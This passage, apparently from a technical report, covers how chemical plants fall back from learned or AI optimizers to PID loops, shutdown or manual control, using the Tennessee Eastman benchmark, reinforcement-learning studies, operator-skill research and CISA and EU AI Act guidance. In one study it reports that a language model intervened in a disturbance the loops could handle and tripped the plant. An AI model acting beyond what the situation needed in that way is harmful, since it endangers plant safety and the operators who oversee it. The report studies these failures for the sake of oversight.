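When the heated tank is at its base-case flow but at 40°C, the heater supplies 84 kW of a possible 150 kW. If an operator changes the set-point directly to 50°C, the base-case PI loop computes a heater demand of more than 500 kW. A reference governor would first raise the set-point by only about 1.4 degrees, which allows for the thermometer's delay, and then raise it further as the tank warms. This avoids saturation and windup without changing the PI loop. But the governor relies on the loop being stable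 and the model being accurate along the route, so engineers have to test both at the operating point where the optimizer left the plant.

The return also needs written steps. ISA's committee 106, which works on automated procedures for continuous plants, gives each task a command, an action and a check on the result. A program could bring the tank without the reaction from half flow to the base case in five steps, each raising the flow by 0.1 litres per second and the heater power by 12.6 kW.

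If the heater responds two minutes late, the temperature falls by about 0.6 degrees in the first step, compared with 2.7 degrees if the program made the whole change at once. If the heater does not respond at all, the check stops the procedure after one step and the tank settles at 45°C instead of 35°C. The check is the most valuable part of the procedure because it catches a fault while the plant is still close to its last good point.

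### When to shut down instead

Gandhi describes two acceptable ways for a plant to degrade after a fault. It can move to a less profitable operating point or shut down safely. Shutdown is the better choice if no waiting point passes the tests, if the crew has lost a measurement it needs for the route, or if no available controller can stabilise the first stretch. Stopping the feed and opening the cooling fully is one option when there is no trusted controller, because it does not require an accurate model of the optimizer's operating point.

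There can also be too little time to return to the base case. If the temperature is 6 K below its trip point and rising by 0.5 K a minute, it will reach that point in 12 minutes. A 67-minute ramp is still possible if the temperature starts falling within the first few minutes. If it doesn't, the crew should start an orderly shutdown before the safety system forces an abrupt one.

Where both choices are safe, the crew can compare costs. Let a shutdown cost €300,000 and a successful return €20,000 in lost product, and let a failed return add €1 million for damage and a longer outage. The return is then cheaper on average if its chance of failure is below

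$$\frac{300{,}000 - 20{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 28\%$$

The chance of a failed return is probably far lower than 28% for a rehearsed procedure, but it may be higher for a route that nobody has tried. The comparison makes sense only if a failed return would still end in a controlled trip and could not injure anyone.

How hot the reactor could get during a shutdown also depends on where the shutdown starts. In Gandhi's reactor, each kmol/m³ of unreacted A can warm the liquid by 200 K if it reacts without cooling. If the feed stops at the normal point and the cooling fails, the remaining A can heat the reactor from 393 K to 482 K. From the waiting point S2, the reactor could reach 579 K, because the richer feed leaves about twice as much A in the liquid. At the hot steady state, almost all the A has already reacted, so the temperature would rise by only about 2 K.

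S2 passes both stability tests, but it would be a poor waiting point if the cooling were unreliable. Gandhi and Mhaskar allow extra terms in the cost of a waiting point, so engineers could add one for the stored heat. A firm limit on the temperature the reactor could reach without cooling would be safer, because no cost saving could outweigh it.

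## A test plant with a base case and an optimum: Tennessee Eastman

Most of the examples so far have involved one tank, one column, or one or two reactors. The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulation of a whole plant with a published base case and published optima, so it could be used to test whether older controllers can hold an optimizer's operating point. Downs and Vogel, engineers at the Eastman chemical company, presented it in 1990 and published the details in 1993. In 1995 Ricker, of the University of Washington, calculated the cheapest way to run it.

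### The plant

Four reactants, called A, C, D and E, enter a reactor as gases and form two liquid products, G and H:

$$A + C + D \rightarrow G, \qquad A + C + E \rightarrow H$$

Side reactions make an unwanted byproduct, F. A condenser cools the vapour that leaves the reactor, and a separator splits it into liquid and gas. A compressor returns the gas to the reactor, while a stripper removes leftover reactants from the liquid product. The feed also contains an inert gas, B. To keep B from building up, the plant continuously vents some of the recycled gas through a purge valve, losing some reactants with it.

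The plant has 41 measurements and 12 inputs (11 valves and the reactor's agitator speed). Downs and Vogel defined six operating modes by combining three ratios of G to H with either a set production rate or the highest possible rate.

The simulated interlocks stop the plant if reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa, if reactor temperature reaches 175°C, or if the reactor, separator or stripper holds too much or too little liquid (Alhazmi, 2026, *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*). The plant is open-loop unstable because the reactions release heat. According to Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues, in *Self-Optimizing Control of a Large-Scale Plant*, a single loop on the reactor's cooling water easily stabilises the reactor. The separator and stripper levels are integrating, so they need their own loops.

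### Five variables at their limits

The table compares Downs and Vogel's base case with Ricker's optimum for mode 1, which has the same product mix.

| | Base case | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $170.6 per hour | $114.3 per hour |
| Reactor pressure | 2,705 kPa | 2,800 kPa |
| Reactor level | 75% | 65% |
| Compressor recycle valve | 22% open | Closed |
| Stripper steam valve | 47% open | Closed |
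| Agitator speed | 50% | Maximum |

The optimum saves $56 an hour, or about $450,000 over 8,000 hours. Most of the cost comes from lost reactants. Higher pressure speeds up the reactions, and a lower liquid level leaves more room for the gases to react. Closing the two valves saves compression and steam.

Larsson and colleagues report that Ricker found pressure and agitator speed at their maximum, and the reactor level and steam valve at their minimum, in every mode. In most modes the recycle valve is also at its minimum.

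At the optimum, a fallback controller has little freedom left. Two of the 12 inputs have to control the separator and stripper levels, which do not affect the cost at steady state. Two more have to meet the production rate and product mix, and keeping five variables at their limits uses another five:

$$12 - 2 - 2 - 5 = 3$$

Three of the five variables at their limits are inputs. The other nine inputs have to control nine measurements, so none is spare. At the base case, the fallback could also speed up the agitator to improve cooling, or move the recycle and steam valves in either direction.

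The optimum also reduces the margin between the reactor pressure and the trip from 295 to 200 kPa. The margin would be only 105 kPa if an optimizer ran the reactor at the normal operating limit of 2,895 kPa. If the pressure rose by 10 kPa a minute after a step-down, the crew would have 20 minutes before the trip at Ricker's optimum, compared with about 30 at the base case.

Holding the wrong flow constant can make it impossible to keep the plant at its optimum. Larsson and colleagues calculated that when the feed contains more inert gas, the purge flow has to rise from its optimal 211 cubic metres an hour to at least 351. If a step-down leaves the purge flow fixed, no setting of the other inputs can maintain the production rate and keep the five variables at their limits. Fixing the feed of C, D or E causes the same problem, although each would have to rise by only about 1% or less.

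### Loops built for the base case and for the optimum

McAvoy and Ye designed a set of PID loops in *Base Control for the Tennessee Eastman Problem* (1994), before Ricker published his optimum. They chose the loops with steady-state calculations and then simulated them. According to Larsson and colleagues, one loop controls the recycle flow and another controls the compressor's power.

At the base case, the recycle valve is partly open, so the controllers can set the flow and the power separately. At the optimum, the valve is closed, and the two rise and fall almost together. Larsson and colleagues calculated that if controllers hold the flow, the power and the reactor temperature constant there, the plant has no workable steady state when the feed contains more inert gas or production has to rise by 15%. McAvoy and Ye's scheme would therefore probably have to reopen the valve and leave the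 optimum, however well engineers tuned each loop.

Their scheme also controls the share of inert gas, as many later schemes do. Larsson and colleagues advise against this because the best value is often close to a value at which the plant cannot run, so a small measurement error could make the optimum impossible to hold.

In 1995, Ricker and Lee compared McAvoy and Ye's PID loops with a nonlinear MPC. The PID loop on compressor power often saturated while the plant was changing. In the simpler tests, the MPC performed better, but the improvement seemed too small to justify the work of designing it. In the harder tests, the PID loops would have needed several overrides, and Ricker and Lee thought nonlinear MPC might be the better choice.

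A year later, Ricker published his own scheme of simple loops and concluded that nonlinear MPC had little or no advantage on this plant. He first assigned a controller to each variable that should stay at its limit at the optimum. He then avoided controlling variables whose best values change a lot between situations. He used the three remaining degrees of freedom to control the reactor temperature and the shares of A and C in the reactor feed.

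Larsson and colleagues looked for better variables to hold at constant set-points. They calculated how much the plant loses with each choice when the ratio of A to C changes, the inert gas increases, or production rises or falls by 15%. The losses from these four changes add up to $9.8 an hour with Ricker's choice and $3.8 with reactor temperature, recycle flow and the share of C in the purge. Either choice would keep most of the $56 saving without an optimizer to update the set-points.

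Their PI loops also worked in dynamic simulation. They held the plant near the optimum through changes in feed composition and cooling water, and followed gradual changes in product mix and production rate. One reviewer of an earlier draft had been convinced the scheme would fail even in simulation. In the first version, the loops disturbed each other. The second version followed Ricker in using the total feed to control production and the ratio of D to E to control the product mix. The reactor pressure then hardly moved when the ratio of A to C changed.

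PID loops can therefore hold this optimum if engineers design them for it. A scheme designed for the base case may control the wrong variables or rely on a valve that the optimizer has closed, and retuning would not fix either problem.

Linear MPC has a similar weakness. *Steady State Gain Calculation*, a University of Maryland teaching exercise, calculates the plant's gains from small input changes around one steady state, and shows that the results depend on the size and direction of those changes. At the optimum, engineers could test the recycle valve in only one direction, because it is already closed. A second Maryland exercise shows that the plant does not settle after a step test. To fit an MPC model at the optimum, engineers would first need loops that can hold the plant there.

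### Ricker's scheme with parts missing

Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, simulated a basic version of Ricker's scheme without the composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, or the overrides, which cut production when the plant gets close to a limit. Across 13 scenarios with three runs each, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs with the basic version and never with the full scheme.

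In one scenario, the basic loops kept the plant running through a loss of feed at normal production, but in another, the same type of fault at maximum production tripped the plant every time. If the losses were of similar size, this is direct evidence that loops may handle a fault at one operating point and fail at another.

The missing components also mattered when the product changed. When Alhazmi lowered the product-grade set-point from 54 to 40 mol%, the basic loops kept the plant within its safety limits but left the grade almost 14 points from its target. The full scheme brought the grade to within a fraction of a point of the target.

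Sometimes there is plenty of time to respond. In one run with a disturbed feed composition, the first pressure alarm came after 2.9 hours, and the plant, running on its basic loops, tripped at about hour six. Alhazmi gave a language model the information an operator would have and let it change set-points or switch on the missing trims and overrides. One model, Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, kept the plant running in all 39 runs. A fixed table of rules prevented trips equally well but was much worse at identifying the cause. The plant kept running mainly because engineers had already designed the trims and overrides and left them ready to switch on.

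Switching on the trims can itself disturb the plant because they change the liquid levels. In the hardest scenario, the successful model cut production in stages while the trims took effect. In another run, a different model intervened in a disturbance that the basic loops could have handled alone, and its changes drained the stripper and tripped the plant. The other 41 of the 42 unnecessary interventions did no harm, but this failure is still a reason to leave a steady plant at its current settings until someone has found a problem.

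### Reinforcement learning on the same plant

Abbas added a learned controller to the PID loop on the valve for feed A, so that the valve received the sum of their outputs. In training, with a 65% feed loss, the learned controller eventually supplied the entire signal and the PID's contribution fell to zero. When the loss was 70%, the learned controller could not stabilise the flow alone, and the PID became active again and helped restore it.

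This is good evidence for keeping a PID loop active, but the test did not include a crash of the learned part. A crash while the PID was contributing nothing would have closed the valve and cut off feed A entirely, unless the software had first initialised the PID. Larsson and colleagues consider the loss of feed A serious enough to need overrides.

Another version switches on the learned part only when a statistical model detects abnormal conditions. The PID loop runs the plant the rest of the time, so control can pass back and forth. The target is always the normal flow, and the learned part never looks for a cheaper operating point. The best combination scored −14,274, about 4% better than the PID alone at −14,942.

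Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, address an earlier decision, whether a trained policy should run the plant at all. They simulate each policy under noise, faults and sticking valves, and concentrate the tests on conditions where it is close to failing. From the results, a program predicts the policy's failure rate $\hat p$. It then adds a margin $q$, based on its errors with about 500 other policies, and approves the policy only if

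$$\hat p + q \le 0.05$$

If $\hat p$ alone is above 0.05, the program rejects the policy. In between, it abstains, and a PID or MPC fallback runs the plant.

On Tennessee Eastman, 5.1% of the approved policies were unsafe. The average across Tennessee Eastman and a simulated paper machine was 4.4%. By the same measure, PID scored 22.3%, ordinary MPC 18.7% and a robust MPC 11.2%. The robust MPC, which was the fallback meant to provide safety, therefore did worse than the policies that had passed the test.

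Jang and colleagues report that the fallback took over in 11.4% of episodes, but they don't report whether it could hold the plant where the policy had left it. Their robust MPC uses limits 15% tighter than the real ones. A cost-saving optimizer would tend to leave this plant at its real limits, so the MPC would start outside its tighter limits, as the heated tank's MPC did.

None of these studies reports switching off a learned controller after it moved the plant to a cheaper operating point. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) covers part of what such a test would need. It simulates a conventional optimizer that moves the set-points of the plant's controllers, but only in mode 1.

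### A step-down experiment

Researchers could run the missing test with existing software. NTNU, the Norwegian university where Larsson and colleagues worked, publishes simulation files and starting conditions for their mode 1 loops. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train one optimizer to write set-points and another to move the valves directly, with a reward for low operating cost and penalties for breaking limits. Let each settle at its own optimum, which may differ from Ricker's.
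2. Prepare three fallbacks: PID loops designed for the base case, a linear MPC fitted at the base case above those loops, and Larsson and colleagues' loops for the optimum.
3. Switch the optimizer off, once at steady state and once in the middle of a move. Start the fallback without a jump in any valve.
4. In half the runs, hold the plant at the optimizer's last steady targets. In the other half, return it gradually to the base case.
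5. Repeat the runs with no disturbance, a changed ratio of A to C, more inert gas, and a loss of feed A.

Researchers should also switch the optimizer off at several points between the base case and the optimum. If the base-case loops work at the halfway point but not at the optimum, the crew might need to move the plant only halfway back to the base case.

Each run should last at least 48 hours, as Alhazmi's did. Larsson and colleagues' slowest loop has an integral time of more than nine hours, so a test that ends after one shift could miss a slow drift. The main results would be the share of runs that trip, the highest pressure, the time outside normal limits and the operating cost.

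The cost of a trip determines how many runs the experiment needs. Holding the optimum for 48 hours saves about $2,700 compared with running at the base case. If a trip costs $100,000, holding the optimum pays only if it raises the chance of a trip by less than 2.7 percentage points. Researchers would need about 110 runs without a trip to be 95% confident that the chance is below 2.7%. Three runs without a trip would still be compatible with a chance as high as 63%. The runs should also vary the timing and size of the disturbances, because changing only the measurement noise would make them too similar.

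The published calculations suggest that in the experiment the base-case loops may hold the optimum in calm conditions, but would probably fail or move away from the optimum when the inert gas increases, especially if they need the recycle valve. They also suggest that the loops designed for the optimum should cope with the extra inert gas, but would probably need overrides for a loss of feed A.

The test simulator should have slightly different reaction rates from the one used to train the optimizer and fit the MPC, so that the experiment includes some model error.

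## The last step: manual control

When a PID loop is in manual, an operator has to notice each error and move the valve. How soon the operator must act depends on whether the operating point is stable, integrating or unstable.

### How long the plant can wait

Suppose the heated tank, without its reaction, is in manual at half flow, and the incoming water turns 5 degrees colder. The tank drifts towards 45°C with a time constant of 20 minutes, so it is 2 degrees too cold after

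$$t = 20\,\ln\frac{5}{5-2} \approx 10 \text{ minutes}$$

This tank is easier to run by hand at the optimizer's operating point than at the familiar base-case one. At the base-case flow, the time constant is 10 minutes, so the operator has only five minutes and must eventually add 21 kW instead of 10.5 kW.

For an integrating level, the time available to the operator is the spare volume divided by the flow imbalance. Suppose the base of a distillation column holds 4,000 litres and its level may rise by 5 percentage points, or 200 litres. If 10 litres a second flow in and 9.8 flow out, the level reaches its limit in $200/0.2 = 1{,}000$ seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the optimizer has left the level only one point below the limit, the operator has about three minutes.

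Correcting a level by hand takes two moves. If the level is 100 litres too high, cutting the inflow to 9.8 litres per second stops the rise but leaves the excess. Cutting it to 9.7 removes the excess in 17 minutes, and the operator then has to raise the inflow to 9.8. If an alarm elsewhere distracts the operator at that moment, the column keeps losing 360 litres an hour.

At an unstable point, a deviation $y_0$ that doubles every $t_d$ minutes reaches a limit $y_{max}$ after

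$$t = t_d\,\log_2\frac{y_{max}}{y_0}$$

In the half-flow tank with the reaction, deviations double about every 32 minutes, so a deviation of 0.5 degrees takes 97 minutes to reach 4 degrees. In the textbook reactor, where deviations double every 15 seconds, the same rise takes 45 seconds, and an operator could spend that long finding the right display.

The slow unstable tank can also mislead an operator. Each degree of warming increases the heat from the reaction more than it increases the heat the water removes. The operator therefore has to add heat to bring the tank from 50°C to 51°C, but holding it at 51°C takes 0.9 kW less heater power than holding it at 50°C. If the operator adds a kilowatt and waits for the tank to settle, the temperature keeps rising.

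### One valve or the whole unit

Single loops often run in manual, as Desborough and Miller's survey suggests. The neighbouring loops keep correcting disturbances, so the operator can concentrate on one measurement.

However, putting even one loop in manual can affect the others. In the high-purity distillation column with a relative gain of 35, if an operator puts the boilup controller in manual, the final effect of each reflux change on the top product becomes 35 times as large. The effect in the first few minutes changes much less, so the reflux loop may remain stable, but its old tuning is no longer reliable.

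Running a whole unit by hand is mainly a problem of workload. If each of $n$ valves needs attention every $T$ minutes and each visit takes $s$ minutes, one person can manage at most

$$n = \frac{T}{s}$$

An operator who spends two minutes on each valve and has to return to it every 15 minutes can handle seven valves. The 13 valves that the AI adjusts on the crude unit at Kawasaki would take one operator 26 minutes a round. Two operators could just keep up if nothing else needed their attention, but they would also have to tell each other about every move that affected the other's valves.

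### What the operators at Yokkaichi said

In Yokogawa's customer story, the plant's staff say that operators telephoned during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of, which made them a little nervous. They have since become comfortable with it. The staff also say that the AI can operate the two valves at the same time, which a person cannot do.

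Operators controlled both valves by hand before the plant adopted the AI. They had to allow for how each move would affect the column's level, and the staff describe a heavy workload. They most likely managed this by moving the valves one after the other and accepting a less steady level and higher steam use.

The column example shows what effect that might have. Suppose opening one heat valve boils off an extra 0.5 litres a second, and closing the other cancels this out. If the operator takes two minutes to get to the other valve, the level falls by 60 litres, or 1.5 percentage points. That is acceptable within the 5% band the staff use now, but it would take up most of the 2% band they hope to reach.

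The operators' past experience is therefore good evidence that people can run the column at its old operating point, but weaker evidence that they could hold it where the AI runs it, with 40% less steam. In January 2022 the people on shift had recently worked these valves themselves, but after several years of routine AI control, newer operators may never have done so.

The staff say that people can learn from watching the AI's unexpected moves. Watching may help an operator understand the column, but it does not give practice in judging how far to turn a valve or when to turn it back.

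### Taking over an abnormal process

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why such practice matters in plants where a person is expected to take over when the automatic controls fail. It cites several studies, collected by Edwards and Lees in 1974, in which process operators moved a plant to a new level. Experienced operators made the fewest adjustments and brought the plant there smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target.

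Bainbridge argues that physical skills fade without use, especially the judgement of when and how far to move a control. An experienced operator who has spent years watching automatic equipment may therefore perform like a beginner. Bainbridge does not give the number of operators or the size of the difference.

The half-flow tank without its reaction shows how the swings arise. When the incoming water turns 5 degrees colder, an operator who knows the tank adds 10.5 kW at once and leaves it there. Another operator checks the thermometer every 10 minutes and corrects the whole error each time, using the base-case gain. At successive checks, the tank goes from 2.0 degrees too cold to 0.9 degrees too warm, then to 0.4 degrees too cold more than an hour after the disturbance. During these swings, the second operator adds as much as 15.6 kW.

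An operator in this position cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a plant fault or the corrections, and further corrections add to the workload. Bainbridge points out that something is probably already wrong when a person has to take over, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge writes that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the examples above, the stable tank reaches its limit in 10 minutes and the column in 17. An operator who has not been following the plant may have to make the first adjustment before understanding the plant's condition.

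Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting its effects. Suppose the tank's heater has slowly lost 20% of its output, and the optimizer has raised its demand to 79 kW to deliver the 63 kW that the tank needs. If an operator takes over, looks up the correct figure for half flow and enters 63 kW, the heater delivers only 50 kW and the tank cools to 44°C. Leaving the demand at 79 kW would have kept the tank at the right temperature.

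Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, and the studies it cites predate learned optimizers. It is consistent with McCormick's remark that operators quickly lose their feel for a plant under MPC. In a much later paper that reuses her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that have since led to accidents and considers them still unresolved. But none of these sources measures how much worse an operator performs after a learned optimizer has moved the plant.

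### Returning before the PID loops go off

Operators tend to move a plant towards familiar conditions. In a trade article on control rooms, Ian Nimmo describes them running a process below its full potential to make their work more comfortable and less stressful, which he counts as a hidden cost. After a step-down, this habit may be useful if the route to those familiar conditions is safe.

The base case helps an operator who remembers the valve positions and has alarms set for them. It helps even more if the optimizer's operating point is unstable and the base case is stable, as with the reacting tank. For the tank without the reaction, the benefit is doubtful, because a disturbance takes effect twice as fast at the base-case flow.

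The return is also harder by hand. In automatic, the heater loop adjusts the heat to match as an operator raises the tank's flow in small steps, but if the loop is in manual, the operator has to change the heater with every flow change. In Bainbridge's account, inexperienced operators made the plant swing when they moved it to a new level. If the crew expects to lose the PID loops, it should therefore make the return while the loops still work.

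For a whole unit, it is usually better to stop at PID than to go to full manual control. The crew can still change set-points, while the loops make the small corrections that would otherwise take up all the crew's time. If too many loops fail for the crew to manage, a prepared shutdown is normally safer than running everything by hand. Manual control is useful for a single loop with a failed sensor, because a PID loop would act on the false reading.

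Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An operator can shut the process down manually if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, she says the process should not be built. For failures between these two speeds, operators can gain time with manual responses they have practised enough to make without thinking. If there are more actions than operators can take in time, engineers should automate some of them.

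The two valves at Yokkaichi have no other automatic layer, so operators there have to go straight to manual control instead of stopping at PID. This makes regular practice more important. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control a plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that is impractical. Half an hour of manual control in an eight-hour shift would reduce the average steam saving from 40% to 37.5%, if steam use immediately returned to its old level during that time. That small loss is worth accepting to know that someone on every shift can take over.

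Manual control practice should include the optimizer's usual operating points. Otherwise operators will learn how far to move the valves at the base case, and that may be wrong where they have to take over. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automatic systems, which need operators to step in least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### What official guidance requires

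In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partner agencies tell owners to make sure any process using AI can revert to "traditional automation or manual". A plant that falls back on working PID loops would therefore follow this advice without going to full manual control. The guidance also calls for incident plans that cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and supplier contracts that specify when operators can disable it.

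In another fact sheet, *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), CISA, the FBI and two other US agencies go further on manual control. They urge owners to practise and maintain the ability to run their systems by hand, and to test standby systems and software backups routinely. The fact sheet addresses cyberattacks, which can disable the PID loops along with everything above them. An owner who plans to stop at PID after an optimizer failure still needs a plan for losing the PID loops, though that plan could be a manual shutdown if the plant does not supply an essential service.

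According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA asked essential services in 2026, through its CI Fortify programme, to plan for operating cut off from outside networks for weeks to months. It also asked them to practise manual operation in case isolation fails and equipment stops working. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns in a guide for the same programme that isolation will trigger manual processes. These could be telephone calls that replace a data link as well as people setting valves.

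If a learned optimizer runs in the cloud, isolation also switches it off. The Australian guide recommends deciding beforehand what should trigger each stage of isolation. This could give the crew time to return the plant to its base case under automatic control. The guide also recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss dependencies between them.

The EU AI Act requires less on this point. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says developers of high-risk systems "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article does not mention manual operation. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans as a way for a system to interrupt its operation safely when something is abnormal or it leaves set boundaries. An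 optimizer could do this by switching itself off cleanly and still leave the plant at an operating point that nobody can hold by hand.

The rules for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, according to Mondaq. Many plant optimizers may fall outside them. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to draft guidelines, covers safety components in services such as water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not name chemical production. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as narrow. A chemical plant's AI could still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by specific EU laws.

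In one of its examples, the Commission excludes an AI system that helps optimize an electricity grid by forecasting demand, because the grid handles its core safety functions separately. A company could make the same argument for a cost-saving optimizer that runs above an independent safety system. The comparison is imperfect, however, because unlike a demand forecast, a learned optimizer moves valves and can leave dozens of them in unfamiliar positions.
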